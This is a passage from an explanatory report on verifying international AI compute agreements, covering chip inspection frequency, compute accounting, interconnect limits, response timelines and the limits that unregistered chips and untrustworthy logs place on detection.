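| 30 days on 49,000 chips | 625 | 1,250 | 7,600 |
| 7 days on 210,000 chips | 1,340 | 3,300 | 27,000 |

Finding the week-long run by its halfway point takes 20 times as many inspections as finding it afterwards, mostly because chips take snapshots so rarely. The run passes the threshold in less than two days, but by halfway only about 16% of its chips have recorded anything incriminating. If each chip took a snapshot every day instead of every ten days, inspectors would need to check about 11 chips a day rather than 75.

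More snapshots can slow permitted work, because pausing one chip can hold up the whole run. In a run on 210,000 chips, there would be a pause every four seconds even at the lower rate, and more than two every second at one snapshot a day per chip. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as rare as reliable detection allows.

A lower threshold also means that more owners of legitimate runs have to explain their snapshots. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues still starts monitoring runs at a hundredth of the banned size, which gives inspectors time to notice a run before it reaches the limit.

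### Watching without a schedule

If the shortest run takes a week or two, monitoring the chips continuously makes more sense than sending inspectors more often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends cameras on the chips and controls around the building when routine inspections might be too infrequent to detect chips being moved and used. Cameras can show that nobody has taken the chips away, but not what the chips are computing.

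The same study proposes compute accounting for that purpose. A data centre keeps a register of its workloads, and inspectors confirm enough of them for the operator to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned run. This works best against short runs. At 40% utilisation, the 1.27×10^26 run would use about half of the million chips' time if it lasted a week and 12% if it lasted a month, but only 1% if it lasted a year, which a state could more easily hide among errors in the register. Ordinary training also repeats some calculations to save memory, so a dishonest operator could claim more repetition than took place and use the unaccounted chip-hours for a banned run.

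Another proposal would limit the connections between groups of about 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange enough data with the others to train a large model efficiently. To start a banned run, the state would first have to replace network equipment in view of the inspectors' cameras, which would lengthen its preparation and give a warning before training started. The study suggests that such measures together should aim to make a violation at least a hundred times slower or more expensive. If slowed a hundredfold, a 30-day run would take more than eight years.

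*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside the chips that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Devices that record continuously have no inspection interval, although somebody still has to analyse the recordings. Whistleblowers don't keep to a schedule either, and could report a run while the state was still preparing it. Baker and colleagues take large-scale use to mean thousands of chips for several months, so a breach of that kind would take longer than the shortest runs estimated here.

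Continuous monitoring is politically difficult because frequent data reveal more than whether a state is complying. Daley notes that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory experiments and how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the data and learn more from them later with better tools. He compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Governments choosing an inspection interval for chips would face the same kind of bargaining, whatever interval the sampling formula gives.

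### Leaving time to respond

Detection is only part of the delay between a state's action and enforcement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues separate four moments: when a state acts, when it commits itself to an account of what it did, when the other side can check that account, and when enforcement follows. The inspecting side wants short gaps between these moments, but the inspected side may prefer longer ones because old data reveal less about its current work.

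For a warning to be useful, these delays have to fit within the time to completion:

inspection interval + time to confirm + time to respond ≤ time to completion

The whole interval between checks counts because a state can start a run just after one. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors need ten days to confirm a suspicious snapshot and governments need three weeks to agree on a response and carry it out. If a state with 100,000 diverted H100e needs at least 55 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, as estimated above, inspectors could come every 24 days. If a state with 660,000 needs only 30 days, confirmation and response would take 31, so even continuous monitoring would give the warning a day too late. Governments would then have to agree on their response beforehand.

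Harack and colleagues describe a way to make the delay less harmful. Monitored hardware could encrypt everything leaving a training cluster with two keys, one held by each side. The state couldn't use a finished model until the inspectors had checked it and released their key. A slow inspection would then delay the state instead of giving it a head start, provided the state can't break the hardware or take the weights out some other way. For small sealed data centres, they also suggest a rule that any unit that loses contact for more than a set number of seconds must be brought in for reinspection.

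### Unregistered chips and unreliable logs

These calculations apply only to chips that inspectors know about. If a state takes registered chips away, inspectors should notice fairly quickly, because they check serial numbers as well as logs. If 100,000 of a million chips were missing, asking to see 22 chips at random would reveal the loss with 90% probability. A monthly check would probably catch that diversion before the 55 days were up, even if the chips had never taken a snapshot.

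Inspectors who choose chips from a register cannot select smuggled chips that were never registered. If half of the 49,000 chips in the month-long run were unregistered, 48 inspections would have about a 68% chance of detecting the run, instead of 90%. If all of them were unregistered, the chance would be zero. Shavit acknowledges that companies have already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to find many of them.

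The logs also have to be trustworthy. A government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its software protections, so Shavit relies on physical inspections to find the damage this would leave. Some chips would also need exemptions, because nobody can yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. A state could hide a training run among the exempt chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a state could probably get around every method based on chips or attached devices until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

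The inspection interval makes no difference for a run on unregistered chips, because inspectors would first have to find the site, using satellite images, suppliers' records, financial audits or an informant.
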